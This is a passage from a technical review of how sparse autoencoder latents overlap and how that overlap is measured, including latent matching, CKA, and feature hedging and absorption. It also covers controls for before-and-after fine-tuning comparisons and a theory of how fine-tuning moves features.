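The encoder cosine of the two determiner latents is only 0.21, so whether a pair counts as overlapping can depend on the choice of encoder or decoder directions. Most studies use the decoder. Zhang and Wang defend this choice by arguing that the encoder direction controls when a latent fires, while the decoder direction is what the latent contributes when it fires.

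They add two arguments about training. The first is that transformer activations cluster around a common mean direction, so a latent whose encoder direction was close to that mean would fire on nearly every input. Sparsity therefore pushes encoder directions to almost 90 degrees from the mean, whatever the latents represent. The second is that two latents with the same encoder direction fire together, so the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by merging them into one latent with the sum of their decoder directions. The usual loss doesn't directly discourage similar decoder directions, so latents that duplicate each other in the decoder can remain.

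The argument from merging is more convincing. In Zhang and Wang's own measurements, the median angle from the mean is 90 to 94 degrees for decoder directions and 88 to 93 degrees for encoder directions, so distance from the mean barely distinguishes the two kinds of direction.

They also tested whether decoder cosine tracks meaning. A language model wrote a short description of each latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, and a second model turned each description into a vector. Across 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs, those with a higher decoder cosine tended to have more similar descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.42, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and it was positive in 130 of the SAEs.

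This is good evidence for a tendency, but with a correlation of 0.42, many individual pairs can be exceptions. The test covers only decoder directions, so it does not show that encoder directions would do worse. The descriptions also depend on the encoder, because they come from the texts on which a latent fires.

Similar meaning is also different from causal connection. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, trained separate SAEs on Pythia-160M's residual stream after layer 7, layer 8's feedforward output, and the residual stream after layer 8. They looked for triples in which a latent in the earlier stream and a latent in the feedforward output together predict a target latent in the later stream. To test a triple, they removed the feedforward latent's contribution and checked whether the target changed by at least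 two of its own standard deviations.

Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 passed. In 88.0 per cent of these, the target had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both of the earlier latents, and in 62.1 per cent both cosines were below 0.4. A threshold on decoder cosine would therefore miss most of the strong connections. A long vector can have a large effect even when its cosine is low. For example, if a feedforward latent adds a vector of length 10 whose cosine with the target's unit-length encoder direction is 0.3, the target's input rises by 3, which may be enough to activate it.

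Triples with high cosines were still more likely to pass. When the feedforward latent and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2 per cent of triples passed, compared with 14.5 per cent of all candidates. Droste and colleagues also found a weaker result on Gemma-3-4B, where both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6 per cent of the strong triples, although they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates. A cosine of 0.4 is also well above chance in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, so many of the "missed" pairs are still geometrically related.

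The two studies are compatible. A high decoder cosine makes it more likely that two features have similar meanings or that one directly affects the other, but a low cosine is weak evidence that they are unrelated. Fine-tuning could strengthen one feature's influence on another without bringing their decoder directions closer, and a study that measured only cosines would not detect this change.

### Matching latents between two dictionaries

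To follow a feature through fine-tuning with two separately trained SAEs, researchers first have to pair up the latents. The simpler method gives each old latent its nearest neighbour in the new dictionary, with similarity

sᵢ = maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ′)

where the prime marks the new dictionary. The alternative is one-to-one matching, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing π that maximises

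Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))

Suppose old latent A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 with new latents X and Y, and old latent B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 with them. Nearest-neighbour matching assigns X to both, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching maximizes the total cosine, so it pairs A with Y and B with X (total 1.4) rather than A with X and B with Y (total 1.1). The average is then 0.7, and A does not get its best match. Nearest-neighbour matching can thus hide a merger of two old latents into one, while one-to-one matching can make a latent appear to have rotated because its best match was assigned to another latent.

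In practice the two methods usually agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports nearly identical sets of matched latents under both, and Paulo and Belrose found that nearest-neighbour matching gave only slightly higher averages. They also found that the average similarity between runs on Pythia-160M rose with longer training and fell when the SAE had more latents or more of them active at once. The SAEs for the model before and after fine-tuning therefore need the same settings and amount of training, or the comparison will partly measure differences in those.

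A higher matched similarity in one fine-tuned model than in another would suggest that its dictionary stayed closer to the original, unless its SAE was initialized from the original model's SAE, as those for the Gemma 3 chat models were. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs that reconstructed activations well even though the researchers forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the directions have moved to match the features.

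Some studies use stricter criteria. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as shared only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction give it the same partner, and both cosines exceed 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also requires both matchings to give the same partner. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies also report how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed such a test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

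### Similarity between groups of latents

Many questions about fine-tuning concern groups, such as whether the latents for refusal have moved towards those for some new skill. *When Safety Speaks a Language* uses a measure of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT in eight languages. For each language and layer, the researchers picked the five latents whose activity was most informative about whether the model's response would be harmful, and the five most informative about which language the prompt was in. For two groups A and B, the similarity is

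DecCos(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ∈A maxⱼ∈B cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

They set this beside the Jaccard overlap, the number of latents in both groups divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard overlap and DecCos can differ widely. In the late layers of Qwen, the harm and language groups for Hindi had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.090 but a DecCos of 0.570. Some of that similarity comes from latents that belong to both groups, because each one contributes a cosine of 1. But with groups of five and a Jaccard overlap of 0.090, shared latents can account for at most 0.16 of the 0.570. At least 0.41 comes from latents that are in only one group but lie close to a latent in the other.

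In the late layers of Gemma, six of the eight languages had no shared latents, while DecCos ranged from 0.077 to 0.129. These values are low, but they are several times the 0.019 or so expected from random directions in groups of five. The study's example of a dissimilar pair, the safety latents for English and Hindi, has a DecCos of 0.021, which is about the chance level.

The group measure did predict side effects. The researchers switched off the harm latents for Hindi in all three models, at layers where their similarity to the language latents was 0.518 in Llama, 0.541 in Qwen and 0.041 in Gemma. The share of output in Hindi fell substantially in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. In another experiment, they suppressed Vietnamese latents associated with harmless responses and replaced the harm latents for Vietnamese with those for Chinese. The share of output in Vietnamese hardly changed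 in Llama, where the similarity between the two languages was 0.028, but the output switched language in Qwen, where the similarity was 0.809. These results fit the idea that group similarity reflects more than a few shared latents, though three models are a small sample and they differ in many other ways.

DecCos is not symmetric, since all of A may be close to a single member of B while the rest of B is far from everything in A. A more serious problem for fine-tuning is that DecCos depends on which latents are selected. After fine-tuning, different latents may be the most informative about harm, so DecCos can rise even in a frozen dictionary. Keeping the original groups fixed avoids this, but then DecCos cannot change at all in a frozen dictionary. A study that reselects the groups should therefore report how much their membership changed.

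### Latents that are active together

The cosine formula also applies to activity over a set of inputs. If aᵢ lists the activity of latent i on N inputs, and aⱼ does the same for latent j, then

cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) = Σₓ fᵢ(x)fⱼ(x) / (|aᵢ| |aⱼ|)

where fᵢ(x) is the activity of latent i on input x. This measures whether two latents fire on the same inputs, with similar relative strength. Their decoder directions do not enter into it, so two latents at right angles can have a value near 1.

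The chance level for the cosine between two latents' activities depends on how often the latents fire, not on the number of dimensions. Latent activities are never negative, so the cosine can't be negative either, and even latents that fire independently have a positive cosine. If two latents fire independently with probabilities p and q over N inputs, each always at the same strength, their cosine is about Npq / (N√(pq)) = √(pq). For two latents that each fire on 1 per cent of inputs, this is 0.01. If fine-tuning made each of them fire on 30 per cent of inputs, still independently, it would rise to 0.3. The Pearson correlation subtracts each latent's average first, so its expected value for independent latents is zero.

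If two features really are active together more often after fine-tuning, either the model now represents the two properties together more often or the test inputs contain them together more often. Running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text rules out the second explanation. Neither explanation implies that the features' directions overlap, although the toy models with correlated features suggest that lasting co-occurrence could eventually change the directions too.

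Researchers can also use activity to check matches between dictionaries. For ReLU SAEs on the vision model CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average decoder cosine of 0.525 between matched latents from different runs, and an average Pearson correlation of 0.417 between their activities. Matching latents by activity instead of by decoder direction did not change the ranking of SAE types.

### Subspaces and whole layers

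When separate SAEs divide the same region into different latents, comparing the regions makes more sense than comparing single directions. Principal angles do this. Let the columns of Q and R be perpendicular unit vectors that span two k-dimensional subspaces. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of QᵀR:

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(QᵀR)

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. For example, two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share a line, so their first principal angle is 0 and their second is the angle at which the planes meet.

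A whole SAE dictionary normally spans the entire space, which would make every principal angle between two dictionaries zero, so researchers have to compare only part of each. Prasanth K keeps the 256 leading directions of each dictionary. Two random subspaces of that size in 3,584 dimensions have principal angles of about 77 degrees on average, and the smallest is about 59 degrees. An average in the mid-seventies is therefore not evidence that the subspaces are further apart than they would be by chance.

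If the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by two groups of latents shrink after fine-tuning, the subspaces have become more closely aligned, but individual features in the two groups may still be at right angles. Features can also rotate a long way within a subspace, and come to overlap heavily, without changing the principal angles.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) dispenses with the dictionary and compares two sets of activations on the same inputs. If X and Y have one row per input, with each column's average subtracted, linear CKA is

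CKA(X, Y) = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

where |·| is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if all the activations in one set rotate together. If fine-tuning turned every feature by the same rotation, CKA would stay at 1 while each feature's similarity to its former self fell.

CKA has a closer connection to superposition than its formula suggests. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, assume uncorrelated features of equal variance and show that linear CKA then approaches the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of feature dot products:

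CKA ≈ Σᵢⱼ GᵢⱼG′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ G′ᵢⱼ²)

Here Gᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ, and G′ is the same table for the other model. CKA therefore depends on how each model arranges its features as well as on which features it has. If both models have the same three features, 120 degrees apart in a plane, CKA is 1. Turning one feature by 30 degrees in one model, so that it is at a right angle to another, lowers CKA to 0.92, although the models still have the same features.

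In simulations with random feature directions, Liu and colleagues found that CKA could be lower between two systems with identical features than between two that shared only some, if the first pair compressed its features more heavily. Drops that large are less likely after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model inherits its directions from the original. But a fall in CKA between the two models can still come from either new features or a new arrangement of the old ones. If CKA later recovers, the arrangement has become more like the original's, but the overlap between any two features may have grown or shrunk.

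## Overlap produced by training the autoencoder

An SAE learns whatever dictionary gives it a low training loss. On some data, a dictionary of directions that mix features has a lower loss than a dictionary of the network's true features, so the SAE's latents can overlap even if the features are at right angles. Researchers have mainly used artificial data with known features to work out how this happens.

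### Too few latents

The simplest case is an SAE with one latent for two features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) trained such SAEs on activations containing two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other, but whether it does depends on how often the two occur together.

Let the features have the unit directions w₁ and w₂, and suppose that the latent has activity 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 when it is absent. The SAE then has only two possible reconstructions: the fixed offset c when the latent is off, and c + d when it is on, where d is the vector that the latent adds. The squared error is smallest when each reconstruction equals the average activation in that situation. If feature 2 has probability p when feature 1 is present and q when it is absent, this means

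c = qw₂

c + d = w₁ + pw₂

and therefore

d = w₁ + (p − q)w₂

For p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the latent's vector is w₁ + 0.1w₂. If feature 1 occurs on a quarter of inputs, the average squared error is 0.1075, compared with 0.1094 for a latent that represents feature 1 alone with the best offset. Mixing the features reduces the error only slightly, but nothing in the reconstruction loss penalizes it. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging".

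The trained SAEs behaved much as the formula predicts. When the features were independent, the latent matched feature 1, and the offset contained feature 2 at strength 0.2, equal to its probability. When feature 2 occurred only together with feature 1, with p = 0.2 and q = 0, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, while the formula predicts a fifth. When feature 1 made feature 2 less likely, the latent contained a negative amount of feature 2.

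The formula is only approximate because a trained SAE also mixes feature 2 into the latent's encoder direction. When the features are positively correlated, this mixing can make the latent fire on feature 2 alone. A strong L1 penalty discourages this extra firing, and it removed the mixing for positively correlated features. It didn't help when feature 2 occurred only with feature 1 or when the two were anticorrelated, because the mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often in those cases. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both correlated and anticorrelated features.

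To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training them, along with an unextended copy of each. If an old latent contained part of a feature that a new latent learns, the old latent should lose that part. In Gemma-2-2B, the old latents' decoder directions shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones, at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents. The effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. In one case, the new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent whose direction shifted most along it responded to "rel", an attribute used in those links.

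### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix them if its L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five features at right angles, with an average of two present per input. Feature 0 is positively correlated with the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. The paper uses BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the average L0 can be a fraction. At an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. At 1.8, an SAE initialized at the correct dictionary moved away from it during training, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of feature 0.

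Those four latents now overlap, although their features are neither correlated nor geometrically close. If unit-length latents i and j contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of the same extra feature, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ. Two latents that each contain 0.4 of feature 0 have a cosine similarity of 0.16.

The paper's proof includes an example that shows why mixing features can lower the loss. It has two features whose directions, w₁ and w₂, are orthogonal, so their true cosine similarity is zero. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both features occur together on another 40 per cent, and the rest are empty. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per input. If the latents equal the features, the SAE misses feature 2 whenever both are present, for an expected loss of 0.4. If the first latent instead points along 0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂, the loss falls to 0.154 and the latents have a cosine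 similarity of 0.55. If the first latent stays at w₁ and the second points halfway between the features, the loss falls to zero and the cosine similarity is 0.71.

The same mechanism can hide overlap. Suppose two features have a true cosine of 0.2 but rarely occur together, and the latent for the first includes −0.1 times the second. The cosine between the latents is then only 0.10.

In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures but left many latents correct. The dictionary's mean overlap was lowest at an L0 of 11, which matches the average number of features present. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features, so good reconstruction doesn't rule out mixing. SAEs that began training with too low an L0 did not fully recover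 when the researchers raised it to 11, but SAEs that began with too high an L0 did recover when it was lowered. An SAE initialized from an earlier one may therefore inherit its mixing.

For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, mean overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, which was also the L0 at which the latents worked best as classifiers of known properties. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Some of the curves of mean overlap against L0 were nearly flat over a wide range, so mean overlap is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for identifying the right one.

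### General features and special cases

A different problem arises when one feature is a special case of another. Suppose g is the direction for words beginning with L, and s is the direction for the word "lion", at a right angle to g. On "lion", both features are present, so the activation is g + s. A faithful SAE would use two latents for this word, but an SAE can use only one if the "lion" latent has the decoder vector g + s and the general latent is off. The general latent can be turned off on "lion" by making its encoder direction g − s, which has a dot product of zero with g + s.

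The reconstruction is still exact, but the general latent now unexpectedly fails to fire on "lion". This is called feature absorption. The decoder directions g and g + s have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the underlying feature directions g and s are orthogonal. A measure based on joint activity would show no overlap, because the two latents never fire together, even though the two properties occur together.

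*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied first-letter features in the Gemma Scope SAEs and found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Hedging is worse in narrower SAEs, so no width avoids both. Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to the pressure for sparsity and hedging to the reconstruction loss.

A wider dictionary can also divide a feature among several latents when a narrower dictionary used only one, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* detects it by training a classifier for a letter on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. A jump in accuracy from one latent to two indicates that the SAE has split the letter's feature. This happened for L but not for N, and splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

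Splitting raises overlap because the resulting latents share a general part. Suppose two latents for breeds of dog each combine the direction for "dog" with a breed direction of the same length, and all three directions are orthogonal. The cosine between the latents is then 0.5, or 0.8 if the breed directions are half as long. This overlap comes mostly from the shared "dog" direction, so the network may well represent the breeds separately.

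### How much dictionaries vary between runs

Two SAEs trained on the same model with identical settings still differ. The following table gives the percentage of latents in one SAE that have a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose measured the feedforward layers, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. The other Pythia results come from Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, and the last row comes from Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. In a Matryoshka SAE, smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation by themselves.

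| Model and location | Latents | SAE type | Latents with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,000 | TopK | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | TopK | 42% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | TopK | about 75% |
| Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | JumpReLU | 61% |
| Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | TopK | 31% |
| Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | BatchTopK | 18% |
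| Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Matryoshka | 16% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, residual stream | 8 per dimension | TopK | 1 to 4% |

To count two latents as a match, Paulo and Belrose require the encoder and decoder directions to agree, while Borobia and colleagues require the latents to be each other's nearest neighbour. The very low figures in the last row may also come from short training, since those SAEs used activations from only 1.5 million tokens, compared with 200 million for the Pythia residual stream. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia feedforward layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

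Latents that fire rarely may be particularly unreliable. In GPT-2, latents that recurred in nearly every run fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, while those that almost never recurred fired on 0.18 per cent. This matters for research on fine-tuning because the latents of interest may relate to a narrow skill that seldom appears in general text.

Borobia and colleagues studied pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, by training separate SAEs on the original and pruned models. After light pruning, 50 to 80 per cent of latents matched, compared with less than 4 per cent for SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts. They take this gap as confirmation that their measurements reflect real effects of pruning. But SAEs trained on two different models should not match better than SAEs trained on the same model. A likelier explanation is that the SAEs for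 the original and pruned models began from the same random weights, since these comparisons all used seed 0 as the reference. The decline in matches from 73 to 1 per cent as one pruning method removed more of Gemma 3 1B's weights is still informative, but the match rate at any one pruning level is hard to interpret.

The same caution applies to public SAEs. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's researchers told them every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed.

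### Overlap between latents that are active together

Not all decoder overlap affects the reconstruction. If two latents never fire on the same input, their vectors never add up, however similar they are. Costa and Tolooshams therefore define effective interference, which for unit-length decoder directions is

Iᵢⱼ = cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

where πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their activities on those inputs. Suppose that M is 4 for two pairs of latents. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 that fires together on one token in 10,000 has an effective interference of 0.0002. A pair with a cosine of only 0.05 that fires together on one token in 100 has 0.002, ten times as much. If fine-tuning made the first pair fire together a hundred times as often, its effective interference would rise a hundredfold without any change in the dictionary.

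Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and about 40 active at once. In all four types, the average squared cosine over the whole dictionary rose during training, while squared effective interference peaked and then fell. This pattern was stable over three random starts, even though the dictionaries differed.

Their explanation begins with an SAE whose encoder and decoder directions are the same. If two latents have a cosine of 0.2 and both features are present with strength 1, each latent reads 1.2, because it also picks up a fifth of the other. The reconstruction is then 20 per cent too large, and the loss falls if the two directions move apart. For a pair that is active on an input, one small training step of size η changes the cosine by approximately

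−2η cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) |fᵢdᵢ − fⱼdⱼ|²

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the latents' activities. The change always reduces the size of the overlap, but it occurs only on inputs where both latents are active. Pairs that often fire together therefore move towards right angles, while other pairs are free to overlap more.

The rise in global overlap is not very surprising, because the decoders started as random directions, which already overlap about as little as possible. Random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 0.00130, and the lowest possible average for 16,384 directions (the Welch bound) is 0.00124. Almost any structure that the SAE learned would therefore raise the average.

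The result also depends on the encoder. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder directions, as most have, latents that were often active together tended to have positive decoder overlap. But the encoder direction of one was almost at a right angle to the decoder direction of the other, so the latents could share part of the reconstruction without disturbing each other's activations. In these SAEs, the positive and negative interactions between latents together came to 40 to 50 per cent of the reconstruction's average squared length.

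A rise in the cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions after fine-tuning doesn't by itself mean more interference. A study should also check how often the two latents are active together and whether each one's encoder direction has started to respond to the other's decoder direction. The theory covers only two active latents and a single small step, and effective interference describes the SAE's latents, not the network's own features.

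### When only the frequencies change

Fine-tuning data can differ from general text in how often features occur and which ones occur together. These differences can increase the overlap between latents even if none of the network's feature directions change.

In a simple example, three features, A, B and C, are orthogonal, and an SAE has latents only for A and B. A and B occur independently. In the original data, C has a probability of 0.1 when neither is present, and each one present adds 0.1. By the hedging formula, the two latents are A + 0.1C and B + 0.1C, with a cosine similarity of 0.01. In the new data, A and B each add 0.4 to the probability of C, so the latents become A + 0.4C and B + 0.4C, and their cosine similarity rises to 0.14. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, that is nearly seven times the typical value for two random directions.

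The best L0 also depends on how often features occur. If the new data activates more features per token and the researcher keeps L0 fixed, the SAE has too few active latents for the features present and begins to mix them. In the five-feature test in *Sparse but Wrong*, setting L0 one tenth too low was enough to cause this mixing. The best L0 depends on which features the dictionary covers as well. For an SAE with 25 latents for 50 features, the best L0 was 7.6, the average number present among the 25 most frequent features, instead of 11.

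Training both SAEs on the same text removes only part of this problem. The fine-tuned model may activate more features on that text, or activate different ones together, and its SAE will then mix features differently.

### Controls for a before-and-after comparison

The following controls help to separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of training the SAE.

| Control | What it guards against |
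|---|---|
| The same width | More hedging in the narrower SAE, or more absorption and splitting in the wider one |
| The same L0, tested at several values | Mixing because one SAE uses too few or too many latents |
| The same text and length of training | Different feature frequencies, or one SAE being closer to convergence |
| Several random starts for each model | Differences that come from a single run |
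| A second SAE on the original model | Mistaking ordinary retraining variation for an effect of fine-tuning |

The second SAE on the original model serves as a baseline, so its training should differ from the first SAE's in the same ways as the training of the SAE on the fine-tuned model does. If the SAEs for the two models start from different random weights, the two SAEs on the original model should too. If they start from the same weights, the baseline SAE should also start from those weights, perhaps with a different sample of text.

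The number of runs matters because the cosine between a single pair of latents can vary a lot from run to run. Suppose a researcher chooses the pair in advance and trains three SAEs on each model. Even if fine-tuning has no effect, all three cosines from the fine-tuned model will exceed all three from the original model one time in 20. With five SAEs per model, the chance is one in 252.

The usual matching threshold of 0.7 is too loose for this purpose. Two latents at right angles could each rotate by 45 degrees until they coincide, and each would still have a cosine of 0.71 with its original direction. Even at a threshold of 0.9, their mutual cosine could rise from 0 to 0.78. Researchers should measure how much the pair's own cosine varies between runs on the original model, rather than rely on both latents having a match. A crosscoder, which is one SAE trained on both models with a separate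 decoder for each, avoids the matching step but introduces artefacts of its own.

The choice of training text may also affect overlap, so researchers can train SAEs for both models on general text and again on the fine-tuning text. If overlap also rises in the original model when its SAE is trained on the fine-tuning text, the new data explains at least part of the increase. If it rises only in the fine-tuned model, and across a range of L0 values, a change in that model's features becomes more likely.

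## How training on a new task moves features

An SAE can make latents overlap even if the network's features stay at right angles. Training on a new task can also move the features themselves. Most research on how this happens comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn several tasks one after another. These networks often lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning is continual learning with two tasks, the original training task and the new one.

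### Rotation, fading and readout mismatch

Masip and colleagues trace forgetting to changes in the feature vectors wᵢ. Further training can rotate a vector, change its length, or both.

If a feature's vector rotates towards another feature's vector, the two features overlap more and both lose allocated capacity. If the vector gets shorter, the feature fades, but it loses capacity only if it already overlaps with other features, because their interference stays the same while its own signal weakens. A feature also loses capacity if an overlapping feature grows stronger.

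A third kind of damage, readout mismatch, can occur when a feature moves but later layers still read it along its old direction. Suppose features 1 and 2 lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a later layer reads feature 1 by taking the dot product with (1, 0). If training rotates both features by 60 degrees, the reading from feature 1 falls from 1 to 0.5, and the reading from feature 2 changes from 0 to −0.87. The two features are still at right angles and still have a capacity of 1 each, so retraining the later layer would fix the problem.

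Masip and colleagues say that later layers cannot make up for lost capacity. That is generally true of linear readouts when a layer has more features than dimensions, because each feature's vector is then usually a combination of the others. When a layer has no more features than dimensions, a linear readout can separate even strongly overlapping features. For example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but their dot products with (1, −0.58) are 1 and almost 0. A rise in overlap therefore does more damage when a layer has more features than dimensions.

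### The feature-reader model

To work out when these changes occur, Masip and colleagues use a small model with known features, which they call the feature-reader model. The activation h is again the sum of the feature vectors wᵢ, each multiplied by the feature's strength sᵢ on the input. A single vector u, called the probe, stands in for the later layers and produces the output

ŷ = u·h

Training on the new task adjusts both the probe and the feature vectors to minimise ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the correct output. Three quantities, all measured on the new task, determine what happens:

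- βᵢ, the average of y × sᵢ, is the feature's contribution, or how well it predicts the correct output.
- γᵢ = u·wᵢ is the alignment, or how strongly the probe relies on the feature.
- Kᵢⱼ, the average of sᵢ × sⱼ, is the co-activation, or how much two features are active together.

The main theorem gives the average change from one step of gradient descent with learning rate η:

Δwᵢ = −ηeᵢu

Δu = −η(e₁w₁ + … + eₙwₙ)

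where

eᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼγⱼ − βᵢ

This follows from the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ, which on a single input is (ŷ − y)sᵢu. The output ŷ is the sum of all the terms γⱼsⱼ, so the average of (ŷ − y)sᵢ is eᵢ, the average prediction error weighted by the strength of feature i. If the output tends to be too low when the feature is active, eᵢ is negative and the feature's vector moves towards the probe, whereas it moves away if the output tends to be too high.

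All the features that move do so parallel to u. They differ only in how far they move and which way. Two features that are always active together, with equal strength, receive the same change.

The theorem relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that the features are known in advance, that their strengths are never negative, and that training changes each feature's vector directly. In a real network, the vectors depend on weights that many features share.

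### Best and worst cases

An old feature is best preserved when it is never active in the new task. Its strength sᵢ is then always zero, so eᵢ is zero and its vector does not move. Weight decay removes this protection because it shrinks weights slightly at every step, even when the feature is inactive.

Weight decay fades a feature slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000, so halving a vector's length takes about 69,000 steps. In LoRA, weight decay applies only to the added matrices, so it doesn't fade the original features.

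Random noise can also move inactive features. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but for orders of magnitude more steps they still represented a deleted rule almost identically to a remaining rule with the same meaning.

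The effect of the learning rate is evidence that noise causes the later change. At learning rate η, a steady push moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt in t steps, while random pushes that partly cancel move them a distance proportional to η√t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a steady change happen in a third of the steps and a noise-driven change in a ninth. Luo and colleagues found the steady pattern in the model's output and the noise-driven pattern in its internal representations.

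They saw a similar order of events in a transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, it had largely stopped writing French, but its representation of French text deteriorated only after that. A short fine-tuning run may therefore change what a model does long before it changes the features that the new data leaves out.

The worst case in the feature-reader model is a feature that is active in both tasks but should push the output in opposite directions. The errors are then large, and the feature and the probe both change a lot. A feature that is active but irrelevant to the new task is also at risk. Its contribution βᵢ is about zero, so training reduces the probe's response to it, and the new task does not reinforce its separation from other features.

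Adding probes increases the danger because it can leave fewer directions in which a feature has no effect on the output. With one probe, a feature has no effect if it is orthogonal to the probe, and in a layer of m dimensions, the orthogonal directions span m − 1 dimensions. With p probes, the directions orthogonal to all of them may span as few as m − p. The features also no longer move along one line, because each change is a weighted sum of the probes' directions.

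Masip and colleagues extend the theorem to a classifier with one probe u꜀ for each class c, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss:

Δwᵢ = −η Σ꜀ (average of (p꜀ − y꜀)sᵢ) u꜀

where p꜀ is the probability that the model gives to class c, and y꜀ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If an old class never appears in the new data, training pushes active features away from its probe, but only to the extent that the model still predicts that class. The last layer of a language model has the same form, with tokens in place of classes. A narrow fine-tuning task that changes the probabilities of only a few tokens would therefore tend to move features in only a few directions.

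### Experiments with known features

Masip and colleagues tested the theory on 80 artificial features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 10 per cent of inputs. The network learned five tasks in a row, with five probes per task, and never revisited earlier data. With four features per dimension, the average capacity could be at most 0.25, so some features had to overlap.

In one condition, the tasks used separate sets of features. In the other, all features were active in every task, but each task's correct output depended only on its own features. Forgetting was greater in the second condition, where the old features faded and overlapped more. Adding probes made both the fading and the overlap worse.

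The researchers also varied how similar the tasks were. Forgetting was close to zero when the tasks shared no active features. When the tasks shared all their active features, the network lost 21 per cent of its original accuracy on old tasks if the features contributed to both tasks in the same way, 33 per cent if they contributed in opposite ways, and 36 per cent if the contributions were unrelated.

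In the first of these cases, a newly trained linear readout recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The feature vectors had grown about 44 per cent longer, and the old probes decoded them incorrectly. When the contributions were opposite, accuracy fell 16 per cent even with a new readout, although the features had gained length and capacity. Masip and colleagues suggest that training had rearranged the features so that interference no longer cancelled out. The usefulness of an arrangement therefore depends on more than the capacity of its individual features.

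Depth made forgetting much worse, even though the researchers added only linear layers, so the deeper network could represent only what the shallow one could. When tasks shared features, the old features lost almost all their capacity in deeper networks. When tasks used separate features, the old features lost little capacity, but some forgetting still occurred, apparently because those features had become longer and no longer suited their probes.

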